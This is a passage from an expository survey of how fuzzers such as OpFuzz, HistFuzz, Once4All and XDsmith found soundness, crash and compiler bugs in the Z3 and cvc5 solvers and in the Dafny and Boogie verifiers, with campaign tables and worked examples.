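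Winterer and Su tested 61 releases of Z3, CVC4 and cvc5 on a million formulas per grammar. They report that 99% of the bugs they found appeared within the first 120,000 formulas. This fits the hypothesis that small formulas can trigger most solver bugs, but they tested only small formulas, so their results cannot show how many bugs need large ones.

If ET finds no disagreement, then no formula in that grammar up to the size tested makes the solvers contradict each other. Random testing cannot give this assurance because it does not enumerate every formula. But the grammars have no quantifiers, and Winterer and Su note that more than two-thirds of the bugs in recent fuzzing campaigns involved quantifiers, incremental mode or other non-standard features. They could extend the grammars, but the number of possible formulas grows quickly. When they allowed 5, 8 or 10 variables, many formulas differed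 only in their variable names, and fewer triggered bugs.

ET can miss a bug when the solvers share an error. To reduce this risk, Winterer and Su switch on the solvers' internal checks. After a sat answer, the solver checks its own model. After an unsat answer, it checks the "unsat core", a subset of the assertions that is supposed to be unsatisfiable on its own. But these checks are part of the solver under test, so they can contain errors too.

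HistFuzz, the tool in the skeleton-enumeration paper, builds new formulas from old bug reports. Sun and colleagues collected 2,898 formulas from the issue trackers of Z3 and cvc5 and reduced them to skeletons. A skeleton keeps the quantifiers and connectives, such as "and" and "not", and replaces the basic statements with blanks. The formula "for every x, x > 0 or x < 5" becomes "for every □, □ or □". The collection contained 963 different skeletons, and about 30% of them occurred more than once.

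They also tested whether the bugs depend on this structure or only on the formula's meaning. They used Z3 to simplify 804 bug-triggering formulas without changing their meaning. In 252 cases, the new version no longer triggered the bug, so the way a formula is written can affect whether the solver gets it right.

HistFuzz picks skeletons at random and fills the blanks with basic statements from the old bug reports. It is more likely to choose combinations that often occurred together in formulas that triggered bugs. Sun and colleagues extracted 108 such patterns, only 3 of which also appeared in the ordinary benchmark formulas they used for comparison. The method concentrates on the kinds of formula that have triggered bugs before, so it is less informative about parts of a solver with few past reports.

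Once4All uses a language model to test new features, which have no past reports. Earlier researchers had asked language models to write complete test formulas, but about half of the formulas were invalid, and calling a model repeatedly was expensive. Sun and colleagues instead use a model to write programs that generate parts of formulas.

For each theory, GPT-4 summarises the documentation as a grammar and writes a Python program that generates random statements following that grammar. The solvers then try to parse 20 sample statements from the program. If any sample fails to parse, GPT-4 receives the error messages and revises the program, for up to ten rounds. The finished program can run indefinitely without the language model. During fuzzing, Once4All takes an existing formula, removes some of its basic statements and fills the gaps with new ones from these programs.

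Once4All looks for crashes and for disagreements between solvers, or between versions of one solver when no other solver has the feature being tested. When answers conflict, it evaluates the formula using the model returned by the solver that answered sat, much as HistFuzz's developers do by hand. It never uses GPT-4 to determine whether a formula is satisfiable. If GPT-4 misinterprets the documentation, the program it writes may produce statements that the solvers reject or may leave out some functions. Either mistake makes the testing less thorough but doesn't change which answers count as wrong.

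Most of the bugs that Once4All found were crashes, which can be detected without comparing answers. Its check for wrong answers is weakest for features unique to one solver. If every version of the solver has given the same wrong answer since the feature was first released, Once4All finds no difference to report.

### From a failing formula to a confirmed bug

The formula that exposes a bug is often too long for a developer to understand. One that STORM generated was 56,832 bytes long. Testers shorten such formulas with a delta debugger, a program that repeatedly removes or simplifies part of the formula and keeps the change if the failure remains.

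Shortening a formula that triggers a bug is straightforward for crashes but harder for wrong unsat answers. Simplifying a satisfiable formula can make it unsatisfiable. The solver would still answer unsat, but correctly, so the shortened formula would no longer demonstrate a bug. The tester therefore needs a way to confirm that the formula is still satisfiable after each change.

Mansur and colleagues tried two solutions on 19 formulas. The first was ddSMT, a delta debugger for SMT formulas, with a repaired version of the faulty solver to check each step. It succeeded on only 4 formulas, partly because it couldn't parse some of the notation that Z3 allows. The second was to run STORM again, with the failing formula as the seed and tighter limits on size. This avoids the problem because everything STORM generates is satisfiable. It worked more reliably and shortened the formulas by a median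 of 86%, but ddSMT's results were much shorter where it succeeded. ddSMT cut the 56,832-byte formula to 272 bytes, while STORM cut it to 11,687. Winterer and Su did not need to reduce ET's formulas because they are already so small.

Many failing formulas have the same cause. In one two-week period, Diver produced 223 failing formulas, from which Kim and colleagues reported only 4 bugs. Testers can sort crashes fairly easily by treating those at the same line of the solver's code as one bug, but a wrong answer gives no such location. They usually group formulas that give wrong answers by the theory they use, and report one from each group. After the developers fix that bug, testers rerun the remaining formulas and may report another if any still fail. The number of soundness bugs counted in a campaign therefore depends partly on how the developers fix them, because a broad fix may remove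 several failures, which then count as one bug.

Finally, the solver's developers decide whether a report describes a real bug. They may also mark it as a duplicate or decline to fix it. Declining doesn't always mean the solver was right. Sun and colleagues attribute the refusals in the HistFuzz campaign mainly to a lack of developer time. Four of the reports that developers declined in the ET campaign concerned an experimental core of Z3 that they considered too early to test. In another declined report, cvc5 and CVC4 disagreed, and the fault was in CVC4, the older program.

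After fixing the bugs that Diver found in cvc5, the solver's developers added the reported formulas to their regression tests, which check that old bugs don't return. Z3's developers had been preparing a new arithmetic solver for two years when they asked Mansur and colleagues to test it before release. STORM found five wrong-unsat bugs in it.

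## What fuzzing found in Z3 and cvc5, and how much of it was unsound

Winterer searched the issue trackers of Z3 and CVC4 and found 146 soundness bugs in Z3 from April 2015 to October 2019, and 42 in CVC4 from July 2010 to October 2019. Until fuzzing became common, nearly all known soundness bugs were found because an application ran into them. In the year from September 2019, Winterer's team ran OpFuzz on both solvers. Developers confirmed 33 soundness bugs in CVC4 and 193 in Z3, more than Z3's tracker had recorded in the previous four and a half years.

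Those 226 soundness bugs were still a minority of what OpFuzz found. The table shows how the proportion varied between campaigns.

| Campaign | Solvers | Confirmed bugs | Soundness bugs | Invalid models | Crashes | In default settings | Share unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YinYang, 2019 | Z3, CVC4 | 62 | 39 | 3 | 17 | nearly all | 63% |
| OpFuzz, 2019–20 | Z3, CVC4 | 963 | 226 | 138 | 548 | 575 | 23% |
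| STORM, 2020 | Z3 | 27 | 21 | – | – | 21 | 78% |
| HistFuzz, 2021–22 | Z3, cvc5 | 111 | 15 | 24 | 72 | 55 | 14% |
| Diver, 2022 | Z3, cvc5, dReal | 21 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 8 of 25 found | 43% |
| Once4All, 2025 | Z3, cvc5 | 43 of 45 reported | 4 | 6 | 35 | – | 9% |
| Continuous fuzzing service, 2026 | Z3, cvc5 | 33 of 42 found | 12 | – | – | – | 29% |

The STORM row is Winterer's count for Z3; by the same count, STORM found nothing in CVC4. In the last two rows, the bug types and shares cover all bugs reported or found, including those that developers had not confirmed. Diver's share would rise to 48% (12 of 25) on that basis, because Kim and colleagues found four more bugs, three of them soundness bugs, that Z3's developers had not confirmed by publication.

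Winterer's thesis gives larger totals. It credits OpFuzz with 1,254 bugs, but this is the number of reports, including 116 that developers marked as duplicates and 153 that they declined to fix. The thesis also gives a total of 1,825 bugs, 483 of them soundness bugs, for five years of fuzzing with several tools. This too appears to be a count of reports, since the reports from the team's five main tools add up to 1,785. By July 2024 developers had fixed 349 of the 483 soundness bugs. Some of the other 134 were probably duplicates or reports that developers declined to fix, rather than bugs that were still open.

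### How many were wrong unsat

People who rely on verifiers most need to know how many soundness bugs produce a wrong unsat. All the soundness bugs that STORM and Diver found do, because both tools generate only satisfiable formulas. Of Diver's nine confirmed soundness bugs, four were in cvc5, three in Z3 and two in dReal. When Kim and colleagues published their results, cvc5's developers had fixed 14 of the 15 bugs of all types that Diver found in their solver, while Z3's developers had not yet fixed any of the eight found in theirs.

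Winterer tried to reproduce the soundness bugs YinYang had found, starting from the original seeds, and succeeded with 20 of them within 30 minutes each. The solver wrongly returned sat in 16 of these cases and unsat in the other four.

That ratio may understate the danger. YinYang had more satisfiable seeds than unsatisfiable ones overall (46,760 against 28,337), but the benchmark collection had only one satisfiable formula for quantified nonlinear arithmetic over the real numbers. Winterer's team left that formula out, so YinYang could find only wrong sat answers in that logic, which accounts for 16 of its 62 confirmed bugs. The ratio also counts only the error that YinYang triggered, though the same defect can produce both wrong sat and wrong unsat answers.

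The published totals for OpFuzz, HistFuzz and Once4All combine wrong "sat" answers with wrong "unsat" answers. These tools account for most of the soundness bugs in the table, so finding out how many of the known bugs could have let a faulty program pass verification would require going through the reports one at a time.

### Why the shares differ so much

Much of the variation comes from what each tool is built to detect. Diver's developers were looking for wrong unsat answers and invalid models, and treated crashes as a by-product. OpFuzz reports every kind of failure, and more than half of its confirmed bugs were crashes. Reporting choices also played a part. During the YinYang campaign, Winterer's team stopped reporting performance bugs after the first few because they found soundness bugs and crashes more interesting.

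The share of soundness bugs also depends on the solver. OpFuzz tested Z3 and CVC4 equally, but 29% of the confirmed bugs it found in Z3 were soundness bugs, compared with 11% in CVC4. Nearly three-quarters of the CVC4 bugs were crashes.

The data offer little evidence that the share of soundness bugs depends on settings, even though rarely used options receive less testing. Of the roughly 575 bugs that OpFuzz found in default settings, 142 (25%) were soundness bugs, compared with 23% of all its bugs. With HistFuzz, Sun and colleagues found 111 bugs, 26 of them in a new core of Z3 that was not yet the default. Of the 55 bugs in default settings, 8 (15%) were soundness bugs, almost the same as the overall share.

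How the testers built the solvers may also affect the split between crashes and wrong answers. Developers put assertions in their code, which are checks that stop the program when something happens that should be impossible. Winterer's team compiled the solvers with assertions switched on and counted a failed assertion as a crash. Versions for ordinary users often leave assertions out to run faster, so the solver may continue after the same mistake and return a right or wrong answer. Winterer's figures do not separate failed assertions from other crashes, so some of the 548 crashes may be soundness bugs that an assertion caught early.

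### Why no share is the chance that a proof is wrong

A share of 23% means that 23 of every 100 bugs were soundness bugs. It doesn't measure how many of a solver's answers are wrong, which depends on how often people's queries trigger a bug.

In the Once4All campaign, Sun and colleagues generated about ten million formulas, and 727 of them triggered a bug, or about one in 14,000. The rate in ordinary use is much lower, because Once4All built its formulas from old ones that had already triggered bugs. Winterer's team regularly ran Z3 and CVC4 on their unmodified seed formulas, most of which came from the standard benchmark collection, and very rarely found one that triggered a bug. But the benchmarks are a poor sample for estimating a rate, because developers and competition organisers had already run the solvers on them and had good reason to fix any failures.

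A solver bug can make a verifier accept an incorrect program only if a query from a real program triggers the bug, the bug makes the solver answer unsat, and the program is wrong in the place the query checks. None of the fuzzing campaigns measured these probabilities.

Fuzzers usually test the newest development code, while users run a release. Sun and colleagues re-ran the formulas behind HistFuzz's 111 bugs on older releases. Only 24 of the 59 Z3 bugs and 22 of the 52 cvc5 bugs appeared in the latest release at the time. The other 65 existed only in development code, and would have reached users of official releases only if they had survived until the next one. Dafny comes with its own copy of Z3, so neither new Z3 bugs nor fixes for old ones reach its users until Dafny's developers update that copy.

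### Which theories the bugs affect

Most of the soundness bugs involved strings or nonlinear arithmetic, in which variables are multiplied together. All 62 of YinYang's confirmed bugs and all of Diver's soundness bugs were in one of these two areas, but both tools concentrated on strings and arithmetic. OpFuzz covered almost every theory the solvers support, and its results were similarly concentrated. Winterer's figures by logic add up to 70 soundness bugs involving strings and 75 involving nonlinear arithmetic, out of 226, or 64% in total.

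The fuzzing papers cite program verification as a reason to care about solver bugs, but they group the bugs by the solvers' own categories of formula, not by the tools that send them. Working out what the results mean for a Dafny user therefore takes some inference.

Most of the string bugs probably matter little for Dafny. It treats a string as a sequence of characters and describes sequences to Z3 through its own axioms, so its queries should not reach Z3's built-in string solver. Other tools do depend on string solvers. Zelkova, a tool at Amazon Web Services, uses SMT solvers to verify who can access what in a customer's cloud account. During an internship at Amazon Web Services, Winterer used the ET fuzzer to test a string solver that Zelkova runs in production.

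Nonlinear arithmetic is more relevant to program verification, since any program that multiplies two variables can produce it. Verifier queries most typically combine "for every" statements with unspecified functions, which stand for the functions and data structures in the program. Only 11 of the 226 soundness bugs OpFuzz found were in logics of this kind, ten of them in Z3. Another 17 were in linear integer arithmetic, which most verifier queries contain.

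These low numbers are only mildly reassuring. OpFuzz tested each logic in proportion to the number of seed files available for it, so a low count can mean that few tests were run. Most of the testing used default settings, while verifiers typically change how Z3 handles quantifiers. Some of the bugs fuzzers found may therefore be in code that verifiers never run, and the configuration verifiers use has been tested less.

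The fixes also show which parts of the solver were at fault. Winterer examined 377 commits that fixed OpFuzz's bugs in Z3 and 101 in CVC4. In Z3, developers most often changed a file in the solver for strings and sequences, with 33 commits. The file that coordinates the whole search came second with 30, and the linear arithmetic solver third with 25. Every verifier query passes through or close to the last two. The commits include fixes for crashes and invalid models, so they don't show how many wrong answers came from this shared code.

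Winterer also identifies rewriters as a weak point in both solvers. A rewriter simplifies a formula before or during the search, for example by replacing x + 0 with x. If one of its rules is wrong, the rest of the solver may work correctly, but on the wrong formula. One soundness bug in CVC4, which its developers labelled major, came from a rewriter for quantified formulas. The developers deleted the faulty steps and wrote a replacement, changing 588 lines.

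Such large repairs were unusual. Most fixes changed fewer than 100 lines, and many changed ten or fewer, typically to handle a special case that the programmer had overlooked. The average fix changed 34 lines in Z3 and 63 in CVC4.

### Two fixed bugs in cvc5

Kim and colleagues describe a cvc5 bug that came from a flawed assumption, not just a coding slip. As a solver searches, it adds lemmas to the formula, which are facts that should follow from what is already there. One of cvc5's lemmas relied on an assumption about the length of a "skolem", a name that the solver invents for an unknown value, in this case presumably a string. The assumption held in the case the developers had in mind, but cvc5 could introduce the same skolem for other reasons, and then the lemma could be false.

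A false lemma rules out values that make the formula true. If it rules out all of them, the solver wrongly answers unsat. The intended rule was itself wrong, so checking the code against it would not have exposed the error. The bug stayed in the solver for about two years, although several other fuzzers had tested the solver by then. The developers fixed the bug after Diver's report.

Sun and colleagues used Once4All to find the second bug, which was in cvc5's solver for finite fields. A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements, where results wrap around like hours on a clock. Cryptographic programs use finite fields heavily, including programs for zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The developers added support for finite fields to cvc5 in 2022.

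The fault was in an operation that computes a weighted sum of terms. When a term was a constant, the code added it without multiplying it by its weight, so cvc5 solved a different equation from the one in the query and returned values that did not satisfy the original. The developers added the missing multiplication.

Sun and colleagues classify the bug as an invalid model, but a mistake of this type could also cause a wrong unsat, since changing a constant in an equation can remove its solutions. Fuzzers that rely on standard formulas would have had little chance of finding it. In a 24-hour comparison on cvc5, none of the six older fuzzers they ran reached the code for sets, another of cvc5's special theories.

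### Incompleteness bugs

Far fewer of the reports concern solvers that return "unknown" for formulas they should be able to solve. Winterer, Mauro Bringolf and Zhendong Su built Janus, a fuzzer for such bugs. Janus starts with a formula the solver can solve and makes small changes that preserve the correct answer until the solver returns "unknown". The solver's developers can then see which change caused the failure.

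With Janus, the team reported 31 incompleteness bugs in Z3 and cvc5. Developers confirmed 26 of them and fixed 20. Of the team's 1,825 reports across all its tools, 114 (6%) were of performance bugs, which include hangs.

Incompleteness may be more common than this suggests, because most fuzzers ignore an answer of unknown. Developers also seem to give these reports lower priority, or find them harder to deal with. By July 2024, they had fixed 38% of the reported performance bugs, compared with 72% of the soundness bugs.

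The history of the solvers suggests that they can become more correct while performing worse. In the ET experiment on 61 releases, fewer formulas triggered bugs in recent versions of both solver families. But from version 4.8.11 onwards, Z3 solved fewer of the formulas under very short time limits, and early releases of cvc5 did worse than their predecessors under longer ones. Some fixes may have made the solvers more cautious or slower, though the experiment did not test for causes.

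### What recent campaigns still find

The counts from 2019 to 2022 are for versions of Z3 and CVC4 that developers have since repaired extensively. Later campaigns have found far fewer soundness bugs. OpFuzz averaged about 19 confirmed soundness bugs a month, while HistFuzz averaged fewer than two, and Once4All reported four in total. These figures are only a rough guide because the campaigns used different machines and searched for different things, but the decline is too steep for those differences to explain all of it.

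Sun and colleagues also tested older fuzzers on newer solvers. They gave STORM, YinYang, OpFuzz, TypeFuzz, HistFuzz and Fuzz4All, a general-purpose fuzzer based on language models, the same seeds as Once4All and ran each for 24 hours. None of the six found more than three distinct bugs. To make counting easier, they counted only bugs that developers had already fixed, and 24 hours is a short run for a fuzzer. Still, the result suggests that the older tools have already found most of the bugs they can easily find.

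New solver code keeps introducing bugs. Most of the bugs that Once4All found existed only in the solvers' development versions, and one developer thanked the team for catching a mistake in the developer's own latest patch. Eleven of the bugs involved theories that were recently added or that only one solver supports. Sun and colleagues argue that earlier fuzzers could not have found these eleven, however long they ran. Older code also contains bugs, and three of those in Z3 had gone unnoticed for more than six years.

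The continuous fuzzing service in the last row of the table takes advantage of this pattern. It runs as part of the solvers' automatic testing and selects formulas that exercise the code a developer has just changed. It compares the answers of different solvers and uses type-aware mutation, which OpFuzz introduced in 2020. In a 90-day trial on Z3 and cvc5 in 2026, the service found 42 bugs, including 12 soundness bugs, or about four a month. Developers confirmed and fixed 33 of the 42 and rejected none as invalid. An old technique can evidently still find soundness bugs at this rate if it concentrates on recent changes.

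Code coverage is a poor estimate of how many bugs remain, and a fuzzer that stops finding bugs may have missed some even in code it has already reached. Winterer took 1,000 seed formulas that exercised 33.2% of the lines in Z3 and used OpFuzz to mutate each one 300 times. Coverage rose to only 33.5%. Yet mutations of this kind had led to hundreds of confirmed bugs in Z3, because they made the solver run the same lines in a different order and on different data. Detailed logs of the solver's steps diverged further from the original run with each mutation.

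## What testing found in Dafny, Boogie and similar verifiers

Fuzzing a solver tests only one layer of the trusted base. Researchers have also fuzzed the translators, compilers and runtime libraries around the solver, but much less, partly because useful tests for them are harder to make.

### Why verifiers are harder to test than solvers

A solver fuzzer such as STORM can pick some values and then build a formula that they satisfy. A verifier instead takes a whole program with a contract. To test whether the verifier wrongly rejects correct programs, a fuzzer needs programs that meet their contracts for every permitted input, which is the same property the verifier is built to check.

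To test for false acceptances, a fuzzer needs programs that violate their contracts. A single failing run proves a violation, but random contracts tend to be wrong in obvious ways, so most random programs are easy for the verifier to reject.

Testers also have no second Dafny verifier to compare results with, as Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues (2022) point out in *Testing Dafny (Experience Paper)*. With SMT solvers, they can run Z3 and cvc5 on the same formula. A rejection is also ambiguous even when the tester knows that the program is correct, because it may come from a bug or from the incompleteness that every verifier of this kind has.

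Finally, the tests are slow. On a laptop, Irfan and colleagues took an average of 152 seconds to generate a program with its contracts and run Dafny's verifier on it. In that time YinYang, the semantic fusion tool, could generate about 6,000 formulas.

### XDsmith: programs with only one run

Irfan and colleagues at Amazon Web Services and the University of Washington built XDsmith, the first fuzzer for Dafny. It generates programs whose main method takes no input and which have no loops or recursion, so each program always finishes and one run shows its only possible behavior.

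Suppose a generated program calls `Grow` once, with the value 4. XDsmith compiles the program, runs it, records that `Grow` returned 5 and writes both values into the contract:

```
method Grow(x: int) returns (r: int)
  requires x == 4
  ensures r == 5
{
  r := x + 1;
  assert r + r > 8;
}
```

The precondition permits only the value 4, so one run shows whether the method meets its contract. If the program also called `Grow` with 7, XDsmith would make a second copy of the method with its own contract. XDsmith produces the assertion with a program synthesis tool, which searches for a random expression that is true for the recorded value, or one that is false. Dafny should accept the version above, but it should reject the program if the assertion were `r < 3`.

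To test the compilers, XDsmith leaves out the contracts, translates each program into C#, Java, Go and JavaScript, and compares what the four versions print.

Irfan and colleagues ran XDsmith for three months on 100 parallel threads, half testing Dafny's verifier and half its compilers. XDsmith generated about 100,000 programs a day. The team reported 31 bugs, and Dafny's developers confirmed them all.

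| How the bug came to light | Verifier: soundness | Verifier: wrong rejection | Compiler | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the verifier | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Testing the compilers | 2 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| By hand, while describing Dafny's rules to XDsmith | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **3** | **8** | **19** | **1** |
| Fixed by publication | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

In one of the eight wrong rejections, the verifier could not prove a simple fact about whether one sequence begins with another. The bug in the last column was in the code that prints Dafny programs as text.

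Irfan and colleagues describe two of the three soundness bugs. One was a missing check on how a program creates an array. The verifier accepted code that Dafny forbids, and Dafny's compilers translated it into malformed programs. The C# compiler rejected the C# version, so the mistake was found before anything ran. The other was a missing type check. Dafny requires that the elements of a set can be compared for equality, but the verifier did not enforce this for one operation on maps.

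In both cases, Dafny accepted a program that breaks the rules of the language. That is a soundness bug, but it differs from reporting that a method meets a postcondition when it does not. Some of the soundness bugs that Equifuzz found in hardware checkers were of the same kind.

The XDsmith tests designed to catch false acceptances found none, but this is weak evidence that Dafny's verifier is sound. The programs had no loops, so they needed no invariants, and their contracts and assertions had no "for every" statements. The verifier passes a program with several false assertions only if it misses all of them. The tests also exercised a limited part of the verifier. One example program from Dafny's documentation ran 27% of the lines in the verifier's code, and 100 XDsmith programs raised this by only a few percentage points.

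Unfixed bugs narrowed the search further. Whenever XDsmith found a bug, Irfan and colleagues stopped it from generating the features involved, to avoid finding the same bug again. None of the 11 verifier bugs had been fixed by publication, so XDsmith probably avoided some of the least reliable features for much of the campaign.

### When the compiler breaks a correct program

Most of the bugs XDsmith found were in Dafny's compilers. Of the 19 compiler bugs, 11 changed what the program did. The other eight made a compiler produce malformed code, which is a nuisance, but the next tool in the chain rejects it, so nobody ends up running a faulty program.

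In one of these bugs, every Dafny compiler translated the check "contains all of" as "is contained in". Comparing the compilers could not have exposed the mistake because they all gave the same wrong answer. XDsmith exposed it by testing the verifier. The compiled program printed "true", so XDsmith added a matching assertion, which the verifier correctly rejected. Irfan and colleagues wrote the fix.

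Another bug was in the runtime libraries for multisets, collections where an element can occur more than once. The C#, Go and JavaScript libraries made an assumption about multisets that was not always true. For the same program, they produced three different wrong outputs, and only the Java version was right. Irfan and colleagues fixed this bug too.

XDsmith could not test loops, recursion or classes, so researchers at Imperial College London built two more fuzzers, fuzz-d and DafnyFuzz. Usher's master's thesis, *fuzz-d: Random Program Generation for Testing Dafny* (2023), presented the first. Donaldson, Sheth and colleagues used both in *Randomised Testing of the Compiler for a Verification-Aware Programming Language* (2024). They switched off Dafny's verifier to save time, so their campaign tested the compilers but not the proofs.

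Both fuzzers compare the results of a program's compiled versions, and both can also work out the expected result themselves, which helps them catch bugs in code that all the compilers share. fuzz-d does this by running the program in its own Dafny interpreter. DafnyFuzz executes each statement as it generates it and tracks the value of every variable. DafnyFuzz can also write the same program in several equivalent ways, for instance with e2 + e1 in place of e1 + e2, and check that the results agree.

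Donaldson and colleagues found 24 new compiler bugs, of which Dafny's developers had confirmed 18 and fixed 9 by publication. They describe 9 of the 24 as soundness bugs, meaning that the compiler produces wrong code without reporting a problem. The compiled program then gives a wrong result or stops with an error that the source code rules out. Dafny's developers had labelled five of the nine as soundness bugs, and Donaldson and colleagues classified the other four. Five of the nine had been fixed by publication. Two of the campaign's reports concerned the verifier, and both were about crashes.

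One of the fixed bugs could make a compiled program do something that a correct proof had ruled out. In Dafny, two arrays are equal only if they are the same array in memory. But when the compiled Java code compared certain collections of arrays, it compared the arrays' contents, so it could treat two separate arrays as equal. Suppose a programmer has proved that a branch never runs, because it runs only if two newly created arrays are equal. The Java version could run that branch anyway. Checking the proof again with another solver or a proof certificate would not reveal the bug, because the error is in the compiled code and the proof is correct.

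Another bug, since fixed, involved the difference between unbounded integers and the limited integers of real processors, which `Grow` also depended on. In the C# and Python versions, the size of a multiset had to fit into an integer of limited range, so a verified program could stop with an overflow error that Dafny's rules exclude. The Java, JavaScript and Go versions handled this case correctly.

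Donaldson and colleagues consider compiler bugs of this kind arguably worse than verifier bugs. One reason to agree is that a compiler bug can break a correct program, while a false acceptance by the verifier does harm only if the program is already wrong. However, ordinary tests run the compiled program, so they may catch the compiler bug, unless people skip testing after verifying the program.

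Even the newer fuzzers reach only part of the compiler. In eight-hour runs, fuzz-d's programs exercised about 46% of the lines in the code under study, DafnyFuzz's about 39% and XDsmith's about 33%. Dafny's own regression tests reached 74%. Easily triggered bugs also hindered the fuzzing. After one bug fix introduced a crash, the share of DafnyFuzz's programs that compiled successfully fell to 3% of its earlier level.

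Boonriong, Zetzsche and Donaldson, in *Compiler Fuzzing in Continuous Integration* (2025), tried to catch such bugs earlier by running fuzz-d automatically on each proposed change to Dafny. While setting this up, they found three new bugs, all of which the developers confirmed:

- a wrong translation to Java, which made the compiled program stop with an error and which a recent change had introduced;
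- a crash in the component that works out names and types;
- a parser error that made Dafny reject valid programs, which had been present since at least November 2021.

Boonriong and colleagues also measured how much the method misses. They took the changes that had introduced 20 old compiler bugs and ran the system on each change ten times, for two hours per run. It found 4 of the bugs in every run, 2 in at least half of the runs, and the other 14 in none. Some of those 14 involved recursion, which fuzz-d does not generate. The experiment covered only crashes and malformed code, leaving out wrong translations because it is hard to tell whether two of them have the same cause.

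### Harmless edits that break Boogie proofs

Testers can also get a program whose correctness is known by taking one that the verifier has already accepted and rewriting it without changing its meaning. Chen and Furia did this for Boogie in *Robustness Testing of Intermediate Verifiers* (2018). Their tool reorders declarations, merges two preconditions into one, or negates the condition of an `if` and swaps its branches. None of these edits affects whether the program is correct, so Boogie should accept every variant.

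Chen and Furia started with 135 verified programs and produced more than 87,000 variants. Boogie rejected at least one variant for 16 of the programs. Large programs that used many of the language's features were especially fragile.

Chen had come across the problem during a live demonstration, with a program of five declarations. These can be arranged in 120 orders without changing the program's meaning, and Boogie verified half of them. Chen and Furia then translated all 120 versions for Why3, the platform that GNATprove uses, and ran Why3 with Z3, the same solver Boogie had used. Why3 verified every version. This suggests that the problem came from how Boogie encodes a program for the solver, and that Z3 could find the proof.

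These failures are a form of incompleteness. The method cannot reveal a false acceptance, because every variant is correct. Chen and Furia also started from programs that Boogie rejects and found that random edits were unlikely to make it accept one. This is mildly reassuring, since it means the instability seldom leads Boogie to accept an incorrect program.

### Three million programs and no false acceptance

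Losavio and colleagues ran the largest search for false acceptances in Boogie. They wrote rules that define what each statement in a small part of the Boogie language does and that a computer can apply one step at a time (an executable semantics). Their tool generates random programs, runs each one by these rules, and then gives it to Boogie. If an assertion fails during the run, Boogie should reject the program.

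The comparison works because, as with XDsmith, each program has only one possible run, so running it shows whether any assertion fails. A program is a single procedure with integer and Boolean variables, each with a fixed starting value. It can contain assignments, `if` statements, `while` loops and assertions. The rules for this part of the language are also much simpler than Boogie's code, so when running a program and verifying it give different results, the fault is far more likely to be in Boogie.

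Losavio and colleagues generated three million programs. About two million used undeclared variables or mixed up types, and Boogie correctly reported all of these errors.

| What happened when the program ran | Boogie accepted it | Boogie rejected it | Boogie timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assertion failed | **0** | 667,397 | 11 |
| It finished and no assertion failed | 6,981 | 349 | 0 |
| It entered an endless loop | 258,808 | 64,998 | 15 |
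| It had not finished after 100,000 steps | 1,223 | 480 | 0 |

The result that matters for soundness is in the first row, where Boogie accepted none of the roughly 667,000 programs in which an assertion failed. Only these programs, and perhaps the few that ran out of steps, could have exposed a false acceptance. Programs that loop forever count as correct because they never reach a failing assertion and Boogie does not check whether loops end.

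If Boogie wrongly accepted one in 220,000 faulty programs of this kind, a test of this size would have had about a 95% chance of catching at least one case.

Losavio and colleagues know that Z3 has soundness bugs, and they give two reasons why their tests did not reach any. First, such bugs tend to appear only with very particular formulas, which a generator that picks statements at random is unlikely to produce. Second, the tester controls only the program, which Boogie translates into a formula, whereas a solver fuzzer controls every symbol of the formula. The test programs contained none of the features that let a programmer influence the solver directly.

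These reasons also limit how far the result applies to real projects. The test programs had no "for every" statements, calls between procedures or loop invariants, all of which are common in verified code, so they didn't test much of Boogie's translation or the parts of Z3 that handle quantifiers. Most of the programs were also easy to refute. Only about 1% of those with correct names and types ran to the end without a failed assertion.

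Boogie rejected 65,347 correct programs, about a fifth of all the correct ones. (The paper's introduction gives 65,332.) Most of these rejections involved loops, for which the generator never supplied invariants. When Losavio and colleagues turned on Boogie's option to infer invariants, about 77% of the rejections disappeared.

Missing invariants are only part of the explanation. Losavio and colleagues examined 40 of the rejected programs by hand and found 23 that needed no invariant, because the failing assertion was in code that could never run. Switching on the option still made the proof succeed for 14 of these 23. Apparently it changes the formulas enough to help by accident, which is the same kind of fragility that Chen and Furia had found.

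### Crashes in VerCors and bugs in C analyzers

In *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers*, Nauta, Gerhold and Huisman (2026) fuzzed VerCors, looking only for crashes. VerCors verifies concurrent programs in languages such as Java and C, and uses Z3 through another verification framework called Viper. The paper lists 29 issues, nearly all of them crashes in the part of VerCors that reads and rewrites a program before any proof begins. The crashes usually happened because VerCors's grammar allowed something that later stages did not handle. The developers have fixed several of the issues, often by replacing the crash with a proper error message.

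Nauta and colleagues say they did not look for unsoundness, and they switched off the back end that does the proving in the experiments comparing their fuzzing methods. When they tried the same approach on other verifiers, they found three issues in VeriFast, two of them new, and one known bug in Viper's own verifiers. They found nothing in Dafny and suggest that earlier fuzzing may be one reason.

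Tools that analyze C programs without running them have been fuzzed for longer. In work published in 2012, researchers tested the analysis platform Frama-C with Csmith, a generator of random C programs. According to Donaldson, this led to fifty bugs being found and fixed. Frama-C also exposed bugs in Csmith, which was designed to avoid undefined behaviour but had generated programs that contained it.

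Testers of C analyzers have an advantage over testers of Dafny because several tools can check the same program. Irfan and colleagues describe an approach by Klinger, Christakis and Wüstholz, who inserted random assertions into existing C programs and compared the verdicts of different analyzers. Among more recent fuzzers, Sherlock found 24 issues in C analyzers, 16 of them related to soundness, and Minotaur found 30, including both soundness bugs and wrong rejections.

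### How often verifier bugs are unsound

The most informative count for Dafny's verifier is XDsmith's, in which 3 of 11 bugs (27%) were soundness bugs. With so few bugs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 61%. OpFuzz found a similar share among more than 800 confirmed bugs in solvers. Sherlock found a much higher share, two-thirds, in C analyzers, which are a different kind of tool.

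Solvers and verifiers differ in how they have been tested as well as in their number of bugs. Solver fuzzers have sent millions of formulas with known answers to Z3 and cvc5. Among the campaigns on Dafny and Boogie, only XDsmith and the study by Losavio and colleagues routinely tested whether a verifier would accept faulty programs. Neither used loop invariants or contracts with "for every" statements, which are the features that require the most work to translate.

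Irfan and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Fonseca and colleagues, who tested distributed systems that other teams had formally verified. They came across several soundness bugs in Dafny's verifier, although they were not fuzzing it. Such bugs therefore turn up in real projects as well as in artificial tests, but several bugs in one study are too few to estimate how often they occur.

Donaldson, who has helped build several of these fuzzers, is not fully convinced that verifier bugs pose much danger in practice. None of these campaigns counted the faulty programs that passed verification in ordinary use because of a verifier bug, and that count would be needed to settle the question.

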